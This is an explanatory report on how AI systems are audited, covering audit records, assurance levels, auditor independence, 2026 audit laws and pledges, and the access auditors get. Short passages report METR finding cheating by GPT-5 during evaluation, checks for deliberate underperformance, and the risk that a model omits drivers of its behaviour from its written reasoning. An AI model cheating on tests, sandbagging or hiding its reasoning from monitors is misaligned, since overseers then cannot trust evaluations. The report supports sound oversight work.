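# Documentation for internal and external audits of AI systems, from design to deployment

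## What an algorithmic audit is and which records it uses

An algorithmic audit evaluates an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria and on the basis of evidence. Regulators, consultancies, academics, journalists and companies' own employees all carry out such audits. In one of the best known, the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that ProPublica found racial bias against defendants of colour. ProPublica worked from outside, whereas a company's own audit team can start before a product is released and can read design documents and test results that outsiders rarely see. Both kinds of auditor depend heavily on records made by the people who built and ran the system, and readers of the audit rely on the auditor's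 own records.

### The parts of an audit

Software engineers had defined audits before AI products became common. In its standard 1028, IEEE (2008), a professional association of engineers, describes five kinds of check on software: management reviews, technical reviews, inspections, walk-throughs and audits. The standard defines an audit as an "independent examination" of a software product or process to assess its compliance with specifications, standards, contracts or other criteria (quoted in the Wikipedia article *Software audit review*). Most of the standard's 32 examples of products that can be audited are documents, such as plans, specifications and designs.

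IEEE made the standard inactive in November 2019. Auditors can find current vocabulary in ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which covers audits of how an organisation in any field runs itself. ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which an auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets the criteria. The auditee is the organisation, or the part of it, being audited. Criteria are requirements, and they can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own policy. Evidence must be verifiable and relevant to the criteria. The auditor compares evidence with a criterion to reach a finding of conformity or nonconformity, then considers all the findings to reach a conclusion, which is the overall result of the audit.

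Much of the reason auditors want documents is that ISO accepts statements of fact as evidence only if somebody can verify them. For example, an engineer may tell the auditor in good faith that the team checked for bias last spring, and the easiest way to verify this is with a dated test output.

The criteria are often the weak part of an AI audit. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) adapted auditing for use by AI developers' own staff. They cite a count of at least 63 initiatives that had issued high-level AI principles, and they acknowledge the complaint that such principles are vague. They still propose auditing against them because there are no agreed standards. This can work only if someone first turns each principle into a requirement that a system could fail. For example, "fairness", which is too vague to test on its own, could become a maximum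 gap in error rates between two groups.

Writers also differ on how independent the auditor must be. *Software audit review* requires auditors to come from outside the organisation that developed the software. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, require only that auditors be operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, so they may work for the same company. The internal audits that Raji and colleagues describe would meet only the second requirement. Birhane and colleagues also require an audit to have an identified target and to aim at accountability, meaning that its result should inform some consequential judgement about the technology.

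Those conditions help distinguish audits from similar work. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, and the score becomes an audit finding only when someone has stated what score the system needs for a particular use. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, leaving out papers that examined fairness or safety in the abstract and papers about hypothetical models trained by the papers' own researchers.

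In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find ways of making it fail. Auditing is similar in some ways, and Raji and colleagues compare it to bug bounties, in which companies pay outside hackers for the flaws they find. But unlike a red team, which can stop once it has found something alarming, an auditor has to work through all the criteria, including those where nothing is wrong. An impact assessment is a forecast of whom a system might affect and how. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) places it before deployment, as a basis for planning safeguards. An auditor may later check whether those safeguards exist.

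All of these activities produce documents that an auditor can use as evidence. They can also overlap with auditing. For example, Raji and colleagues make a social impact assessment one of the auditors' tasks in SMACTR, their five-stage framework for internal audits.

### System records, working papers and the audit report

The term "audit documentation" often covers three kinds of documents that differ in author or use. System records are the auditee's documents about its system, including requirements, data descriptions, test results and logs. The auditor writes working papers during the audit to show what they examined and how they reached their conclusions. The audit report, in its full or public version, presents the auditor's scope, findings and conclusion.

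Larkfield, an invented company, sells a tool that shortlists job applicants from their CVs. It promises customers that the tool meets the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice. The selection rate for any group of applicants should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. An auditor comes to check the promise.

Larkfield hands over its system records, including the requirements document that contains the promise, a description of the CVs used for training, a test report that gives a ratio of 0.86, and the tool's logs. From the March logs, the auditor finds that the tool shortlisted 180 of the 1,200 women who applied, or 15%, and 300 of the 1,500 men, or 20%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, which is below the required 0.80.

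The working papers contain the March extract, a note on why the auditor chose March, the calculation, and notes from an interview in which an engineer explains that the test report concerned version 1.3 of the tool, while version 1.4 was running in March. The audit report, which is much shorter, identifies the version, the month and the rule, records a nonconformity, and concludes that during the period examined the tool did not do what Larkfield had promised.

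A customer who doubts the arithmetic needs the working papers, because the audit report gives only the result. A customer who suspects that the logs are incomplete has to check the system records. Larkfield's test report is the company's own claim about its product, not an audit report, and it covers a version no longer in use. If nobody at Larkfield recorded what changed between the versions, the auditor can still report the 0.75 but cannot say whether the drop came from a new threshold or from different applicants in March.

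ISO keeps the same separation, with different clauses for reviewing the auditee's documented information, managing the audit's own records and preparing the report. Raji and colleagues sort the documents in their framework by author: the auditors, the product and engineering teams, or both together. They also describe a case where this sorting does not work, because documentation is missing and the auditor may require the product team to write it after the fact or may write it personally. The new document fills a gap for the next audit but is poor evidence about the past. For example, a description of the training data that an auditor drafts in the second week of an audit cannot show what the developers knew when they chose the data.

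### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors could both report that Larkfield's tool meets the rule but mean different things, because one looked much harder than the other. Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, defines both by engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still be "meaningful", which IAASB explains as raising readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount.

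*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives sample wording for the conclusion at each level. Reasonable assurance leads to a positive conclusion, such as "in our opinion, the management assertion on XYZ is reasonably stated". With limited assurance the conclusion is negative, and the practitioner writes that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement. Neither level of assurance is absolute, because some risk always remains.

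If the March ratio at Larkfield had been 0.85, an auditor might have offered limited assurance after reading the test report, interviewing an engineer and checking one month of logs. Reasonable assurance would have required much more work, perhaps checking a year of logs, tracing a sample of entries back to the original CVs, and testing whether the logs capture every application. Limited assurance is worded negatively, and a reader who skims it can easily mistake it for a finding that the system has no problems.

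The quality of the records limits how much assurance an audit can give. ICAEW contrasts company accounts, which are produced by a double-entry system with built-in checks, with a carbon footprint that one person calculated on a spreadsheet. Many AI test results are probably closer to the spreadsheet. If the practitioner can obtain neither reasonable nor limited assurance, and a qualified conclusion would not meet the readers' needs, IAASB requires the practitioner to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

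### The stages of a system's life

Akula and Garibay divide the life-cycle of an AI application into data management, model selection, development and operation, and argue that an auditor can examine each phase separately. Their scheme has no separate phase for the decision to build the system or for its withdrawal, and audits often need to cover both. The life-cycle below includes them, along with a separate stage for testing.

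| Stage | What happens | What is hard to reconstruct without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The team sets the purpose, the intended users and the requirements | What the system was for, which uses the team ruled out, who approved it |
| Data collection | The team gathers, cleans and labels data | Where the data came from, what the team removed, who did the labelling |
| Development | The team chooses and trains a model and sets thresholds | Which options the team rejected and why, which data and code produced which version |
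| Testing | The team measures the system against the requirements | Which version the team tested, on which cases, and how many failed runs came before the pass |
| Deployment | People rely on the outputs while the team monitors and updates the system | What the system did in a particular case, and which version did it |
| Retirement | The operator withdraws the system | What became of the model and data, and the basis of old decisions that people still dispute |

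Some of these losses can be repaired, since an auditor can rerun a missing test if the old version of the model survives. But nobody can rerun an unrecorded planning meeting, and an input that the system did not log is usually gone. Raji and colleagues point in particular to the planning stage, where developers may never have documented the requirements, which can make it difficult to trace a model's output back to them. Verma and colleagues link poor data documentation to missing detail about irregularities in processing and to weak oversight of labelling, and they are especially concerned about datasets from outside vendors.

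Teams also repeat stages. A team that sees odd results in deployment collects more data, retrains and tests again, so a record without a version number may describe a system that no longer exists. The problem is worse in machine learning than in ordinary software because a model mixes its data sources together, and a small change in one source can change the model's behaviour everywhere. Raji and colleagues take this point and its label, "Change Anything Change Everything", from an earlier paper by Sculley and colleagues.

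Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to undergo systematic and independent evaluation, and they distinguish it from explainability. An auditor who cannot explain why a model ranked one CV above another may still be able to establish, from logs and test records, whether its shortlists met the four-fifths rule.

### Where the practice came from

Raji and colleagues trace their approach to finance, aerospace and medical devices. When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and audited "around the computer". The Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, both in the 1970s, pushed companies to build internal controls into their accounting systems. An internal control is a check within a process, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment may not also make it. Auditors then had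 more reason to examine the systems directly, for example with a control test, which checks that a documented safeguard exists and works.

Aerospace contributed traceability, the practice of linking each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights as a result of the industry's safety work, though they also mention the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Documentation accounts for only part of that rate, since manufacturers, airlines and regulators made many other changes over the same decades. Traceability also applies only partly to AI, because an engineer can link a line of code to a requirement, but no one can readily do the same for the weights of a trained model.

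The closest model for an AI developer's file comes from medical devices. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) training slides by Tartal, reports that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary device recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. Congress authorised the FDA to require such controls in 1990, and the requirement took effect in 1997. The slides give the example of an imaginary device that has to be "portable". The firm first writes down a target weight of 3 lb ± 1 kg, then corrects the mixed units to 3 lb ± 1 lb. A prototype weighs 3.2 lb, which is within the target range. A review then identifies lifeguards and the Coast Guard as users, so the team adds a requirement that the device fit in a standard emergency bag, packs a bag to check the fit, and has Coast Guard crews carry it. Each step leaves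 a record, so an auditor can later trace the bag requirement back to the original requirement that the device be portable.

Raji and colleagues call the file that holds such records the design history file, and much of the AI literature has copied the term. The term is now out of date in US law, because the FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) dropped it when adopting the international standard ISO 13485. Clause 7.3.10 of that standard requires a "design and development file" instead. Its contents are much the same, since it must contain or reference the records that show compliance with the design requirements, including the development plan. Under the text in force, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the design requirements apply to makers of all medium- and high-risk devices and of some low-risk ones, including any automated with software.

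The FDA's new rule took effect on 2 February 2026. The old rule had kept inspectors from reading manufacturers' internal audit reports. *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), an FDA page that answers manufacturers' questions, confirms that inspectors may now read these reports, along with supplier audit reports and management reviews.

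## Internal and external audits: who audits, when and why

Internal and external audits of AI systems can draw on each other, much as an FDA inspector who reads a manufacturer's internal audit report relies on work that the manufacturer's staff did for their own management. Writers disagree about how to distinguish the two kinds of audit.

### First-, second- and third-party audits

Quality auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself or hires someone to do it on its behalf. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation, most often a customer, audits it. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certification company or a government agency, does the audit. First-party audits count as internal, and the other two types count as external.

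Larkfield could face all three kinds of audit. Its compliance staff might check each new version of its shortlisting tool before release. A supermarket chain that uses the tool might send its own analysts, because rejected applicants would complain to the chain. A certification company might test the tool against a published standard and issue a certificate that any customer can read. All of these auditors could use the same logs and the same four-fifths rule. But Larkfield and the supermarket chain would probably keep their findings private, so only the certificate would be useful to outsiders.

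The meaning of "internal audit" is less settled in writing about AI. The guide to algorithmic auditing from Eticas, an auditing organisation based in Barcelona, calls an audit "internal" if the auditors work with the developer, even when they are independent of it. Raji and colleagues use the word for audits by a dedicated team of the company's own employees. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and gives it independent assurance about the company's controls. They accept that a company may outsource some or all of this work.

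Suppose a company invites an independent firm to audit its AI system and gives the firm access to its records. Eticas would call the audit internal because the company is cooperating, and Raji and colleagues would call it external because the auditors are not employees. For Gomez and colleagues, it would depend on whether the firm was serving as the company's internal audit function and reporting to its board. The most useful test for a reader is probably who the auditors report to, because whoever receives the report largely decides what happens to it.

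### Timing, purpose, audience and power over a launch

| | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | During development and before launch, often repeatedly | Usually after launch, though developers now commission some outside tests earlier |
| Purpose | To find problems while the team can still fix them, and to check that staff follow company policy | To check a claim or a legal duty for people who cannot check it themselves |
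| Audience | Product teams, management and the board | Customers, regulators, the public, or whoever commissioned the audit |
| Power over a launch | Can advise management to delay or cancel | Seldom any direct power; works through contracts, law or publicity |

These are tendencies, and timing has changed the most since 2020. Gomez and colleagues report that many developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now build outside evaluations into their release process. The research organisation METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research tests them for scheming and deception, and Irregular tests their ability to carry out cyberattacks. But each evaluation covers a particular technical claim. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence of assurance about how the companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety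 frameworks. The external schemes also largely excluded risks from a company's internal use of a model before release.

Neither internal nor external auditors can normally veto a launch. Raji and colleagues want internal audits to inform the decision to abandon a product whose risks outweigh its benefits, but management still makes that decision. An external auditor has to rely on someone else to act, such as a customer who refuses to sign or a regulator who can impose a fine. An internal auditor's advice will carry more weight if the board has already adopted a rule that no model ships until the team has dealt with the auditor's findings.

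The audience also affects what auditors can report. An internal auditor can mention a suspicion to the product team the same day for the team to look into. An external auditor who publishes a suspicion may have to defend it against the company's lawyers, so an external report will probably contain fewer findings, with more evidence for each.

### The 2020 case for auditing from inside

Raji and colleagues argue for internal audits in roughly these steps:

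1. Outside auditors usually examine a system after launch, when it may already have harmed people.
2. Employees can examine the system before launch, with access that outsiders lack, and can get problems fixed.
3. A company's own employees should therefore audit a system throughout its development.

The claim that outside auditors come in late fairly described the field in 2020. One of the paper's examples, an external audit of facial analysis systems, found large gaps in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Companies were already selling such systems when the audit took place. But developers can change this custom by inviting outside auditors in earlier, as frontier developers have partly done.

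The main argument for having employees audit a system is that they have more access to it. Raji and colleagues observe that outside auditors could see only a model's outputs, for example through an API (an interface that lets other programs query the model), because companies often protected training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Employees can examine this material. If they find that a model performs badly for one group, they can trace the problem to a choice of data and work on it with the product team before release.

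I think the conclusion goes further than the premises.

The premises support auditing early and with good access, which an outsider with the right contract could also do. But employees can stay to see changes through. Raji and colleagues expect them to recommend changes to the whole engineering process so that later projects become easier to audit, and an outsider who leaves after six weeks is less likely to follow up on those changes. Raji and colleagues also accept that the audit process is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is not how AI companies usually work.

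The argument also assumes that employees will report what they find and that management will listen. Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, and some may own its shares. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that credible outside experts are less affected by its internal considerations. Eight of the nine people who wrote the paper gave Google as their affiliation, so they were describing a position close to their own. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise among the possible advantages of outside assessment.

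A fixed audit method partly answers this objection. Raji and colleagues cite international surveys of tax compliance, which found that a fixed and vetted method was one of the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect audit results and pay in full. The comparison is loose, because a tax inspector can impose penalties and does not work for the taxpayer. Still, a method written down before the audit begins makes it harder to drop an awkward test quietly.

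Raji and colleagues also reply that internal audits leave records that third parties can use later. If Larkfield's staff recorded in February that version 1.4 had failed a test, an outside auditor in June can ask what the company did about it. This works only if Larkfield keeps the record and hands it over. Employees may write less in the file if they expect outsiders to read it, a possible drawback of the FDA's new rule.

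### Setting up an internal audit function

The internal audits that Raji and colleagues describe follow a single product through development. Many large organisations also have a permanent internal audit function, which checks controls across the organisation. Gomez and colleagues date internal auditing to the 1930s and note that such functions are now standard in listed companies, financial services and public bodies. They examine how a frontier AI developer could set one up, including what it should audit, who should staff it and how often it should report.

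The function can audit the model, the systems around it or the company's governance. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful outputs when users try to get past them. At the system level, they check who can use unreleased models, whether monitoring works, and how well the company protects the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft. Governance audits cover who can approve a release, how staff escalate a concern, and what the board does about it.

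Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits high on cost, on friction with releases, and on how quickly the findings go out of date, since people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. They rate system-level audits medium on all three and governance audits low. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. A company that chose the cheapest option would get a governance audit, which is the furthest from the model, and could have an excellent escalation policy but filters that fail. A model-level audit alone also leaves gaps, because it offers no protection against somebody stealing the weights. Gomez and colleagues think an audit that combines the levels holds up best over time, though it is expensive.

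The company can staff internal audit with its own employees, outsource it to a provider, or co-source it, with an employee called the chief audit executive working alongside outside specialists. In-house and co-sourced teams expose less sensitive information to outsiders, but a fully outsourced team raises fewer doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in co-sourcing because the company can vary how much information each person sees and still benefit from outside credibility. The chief audit executive also proposes the audit plan for the board's approval. Because so much depends on this employee, it matters whether the chief executive can dismiss them. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett's earlier warning that genuine independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

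Audits can be annual, half-yearly, quarterly, continuous or triggered by particular events. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take up more of the development and safety teams' time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release three models between annual audits. They recommend different frequencies for different subjects. For example, a company might check its filters continuously, its access controls every quarter and its board oversight once a year.

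Developers that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already have to make some of these choices. Under commitment 8, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, a signatory must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how it manages systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose whether employees or outsiders do the assessment, so an internal audit function is one way to meet the commitment. An auditor checking compliance could start by asking for the document that assigns this responsibility.

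### Who pays the auditor

Suppose Larkfield's board pays an accounting firm to check the company's controls and report back privately. This is a first-party audit, because the firm is acting on Larkfield's behalf. The board sets the scope, receives the report and decides whether anyone else may read it. "Outsourced internal audit" is the accurate name, even though the auditors are outsiders with their own employer and reputation. Customers might reasonably expect the firm to be franker than Larkfield's own staff, but if they cannot read the report, they must rely on Larkfield's account of what the firm found.

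Now suppose Larkfield hires the firm to check the four-fifths promise and publish its conclusion. This audit is external because people outside Larkfield carry it out for Larkfield's customers. Whether it is also independent depends on how much control Larkfield gains by paying the firm. The fee alone does not settle this, since listed companies also pay the auditors of their accounts. But Larkfield could make the fee depend on a good result, offer the lead auditor a job, or hint that next year's contract is at risk.

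Recent US state laws restrict how AI auditors are paid and when they can seek jobs with the companies they audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits a large developer from making an auditor's payment depend on the results, and prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other. Under California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the state will designate qualified auditors, who may accept payment from the company they assess at reasonable market rates, provided it doesn't depend on the results. The state must also consider whether the auditors are free of the company's control in reaching conclusions. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a companion law bans auditors from seeking or accepting employment with the auditee while they are taking part in the audit.

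Hints about next year's contract are harder to regulate. The Illinois audit clause requires an annual audit and lets the developer choose the auditor, with no limit on how many times the same firm may serve. An auditor who wants the work again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. Reputation may restrain some firms. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Andersen approved them despite having a reputation to protect.

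The Illinois Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a contract to run a developer's internal audit function would disqualify a firm from the yearly external audit. It probably should, because the external auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls, and the firm would be reviewing its own earlier work.

Auditors who take no money from the auditee avoid these problems but usually lose access. ProPublica chose its own target and needed nobody's permission to publish, but it had to study COMPAS from outside.

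### Who has promised or must hire an outside auditor

The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six AI companies and President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should have controls on its models during training and deployment, and both an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check whether those controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them.

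The accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to form the internal team and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

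These commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts immediately may have no agreed criteria to audit against. The pledge creates no legal duty, and Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

Although the accord's auditors are called external, they report to a committee of the company's board. If nobody else receives their findings, these audits will resemble Larkfield's outsourced internal audit more than an audit for customers.

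Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Narrower audit requirements already existed, such as New York City's for hiring tools. The Illinois bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

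The duty covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first meet this definition if that is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, subject to the developer's security rules.

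The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The framework must address ten topics, including the developer's internal use of its models, a topic Gomez and colleagues had found largely missing from external schemes. But the developer writes the framework, and therefore many of the audit criteria, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a framework that requires very little.

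The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Unlike the White House accord, the Act ensures that at least part of the report reaches people outside the company. The audit clause does not set a deadline for completing the first report.

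According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can seek them. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to need an audit, so the prospect of an embarrassing public report may be a stronger incentive to comply.

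A developer may eventually be able to satisfy the Act by following federal rules instead. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its requirements, including those on third-party audits, are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. The White House accord seems unlikely to qualify because it is a voluntary pledge.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for auditors, called "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending them. Failure to maintain adequate documentation is one of the grounds for suspension the agency must consider. The law expressly does not require an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. It does give companies a reason to volunteer for one, because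 in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

Under AB 1405, the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering.

California's earlier frontier law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management and has them disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits this approach with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of the Illinois audit duty in California or New York law. In Virginia, legislators have asked a state commission to recommend a licensing scheme for auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition.

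Firms that no state has vetted may carry out the first Illinois audits, because California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois duty begins and its registry may not open until a year later.

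## What auditors are allowed to see

From 2028, an auditor working under the Illinois Act will be entitled to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. An ordinary user's account is enough to answer some audit questions, but others require the model's weights, the company's files or a conversation with an engineer.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs, but cannot see how the system produced them. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities a language model assigned to different words, or its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering). White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, the architecture and the activations (the values a model computes while processing an input).

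An auditor with black-box access to Larkfield's tool could submit a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name. If the tool shortlisted noticeably more of the CVs with men's names, the auditor would know that names affect the results, but not why. If the auditor found no difference, that would hold only for CVs like the ones submitted. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds in a frontier model is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. They add that evaluators cannot always tell which model they are testing, because some providers switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded.

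METR had grey-box access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, which would have been hard to tell from test scores alone. But this method works only if the model's written reasoning includes what drives its behaviour, and a model may learn in training to leave some of it out.

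An auditor with white-box access can change a model as well as observe it. If a model fails every test of its ability to write malicious software, the auditor could briefly train a copy on similar tasks. A sudden jump in the copy's scores would suggest that the model already had most of the ability and that the earlier tests had missed it. But the auditor can't learn from the weights who approved the model's release, or whether the developer ran a test six times and reported only the best result.

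### Access to documents and staff

To answer questions like those, an auditor needs access to documents and people, which is separate from access to the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, and the term also covers training data, source code and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. A company could hand over a model's weights and withhold its documents, or do the reverse.

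An auditor with the company's files could compare the dates of the release approval and the last safety test, and might find that a manager approved the release before the tests had finished. Nobody could discover that by querying the model. But the auditor could not learn from the files how the model would behave in situations nobody at the company had tried.

Interviews help an auditor check whether staff follow the written procedure, and can reveal unwritten practices. They work only if employees feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI said that it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of the three, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the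 problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The first two levels roughly match accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, and the other two go further. The readiness dates are estimates from January 2026.

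| Level | Duration | Documents | Methods | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Signed statements from the company, an organisation chart, an overview of safeguards | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming, interviews about who reports to whom | Achievable now, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Safety cases, decision records, records of computing use, samples of logs and training data, past incidents | Rerunning some of the company's own evaluations, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the deployed one, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
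| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full safety cases, all training data, detailed logs, internal messages about safety and security | Automated monitoring of models and computing use, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with logs that reveal any tampering | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, several independent audit teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

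A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It first appears at AAL-2.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They can catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents, but they would miss an undisclosed system or anything the company deliberately hid. Brundage and colleagues give a suitably narrow sample conclusion, which says that in three weeks of testing through an API, the auditors "found no evidence" that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

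At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect when a company has sloppy safety practices or reports only its favourable results. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

An AAL-3 audit drops most of that assumption. All of the company's activities are in scope by default, and the auditors track its computing use closely enough to notice an undisclosed major training run. A very sceptical reader could still suspect the company of tampering with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to address that suspicion, and Brundage and colleagues borrow its standard from the verification of arms control treaties. They suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards.

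They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the Illinois duty, so cost is probably not the main reason audits have been shallow. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

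Brundage and colleagues describe the model access at AAL-1 as black-box, but it includes chains of thought and output probabilities, which they define elsewhere as grey-box. Two auditors could therefore use the same label for quite different access. For readers of an audit report, a list of what the auditor received is more informative than the label.

### Outside assessment in December 2025 and since

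Brundage and colleagues also surveyed how outsiders were assessing frontier AI as of December 2025. They used published sources where they could and their own experience elsewhere. Some of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work firsthand but would also benefit from wider access.

Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. A few could test a model before launch, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead, and some had only days to do the work. Evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documents about how a developer had trained its model. The pilots that gave the most access, which involved METR and Apollo Research, provided at most API access, chains of thought, versions of a model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, some non-public documents, private assurances from the company,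 and a single staff interview.

Like Gomez and colleagues, they found that few assessments looked beyond the model to the company's governance. Most assessments also covered a system at only one point in time, since companies often updated it without giving outsiders another chance to test it. Developers and evaluators agreed terms in confidential contracts, so the public seldom knew who had controlled the scope of an assessment or the right to publish its results. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors.

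The best-documented change since then is at Anthropic. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the evaluator SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

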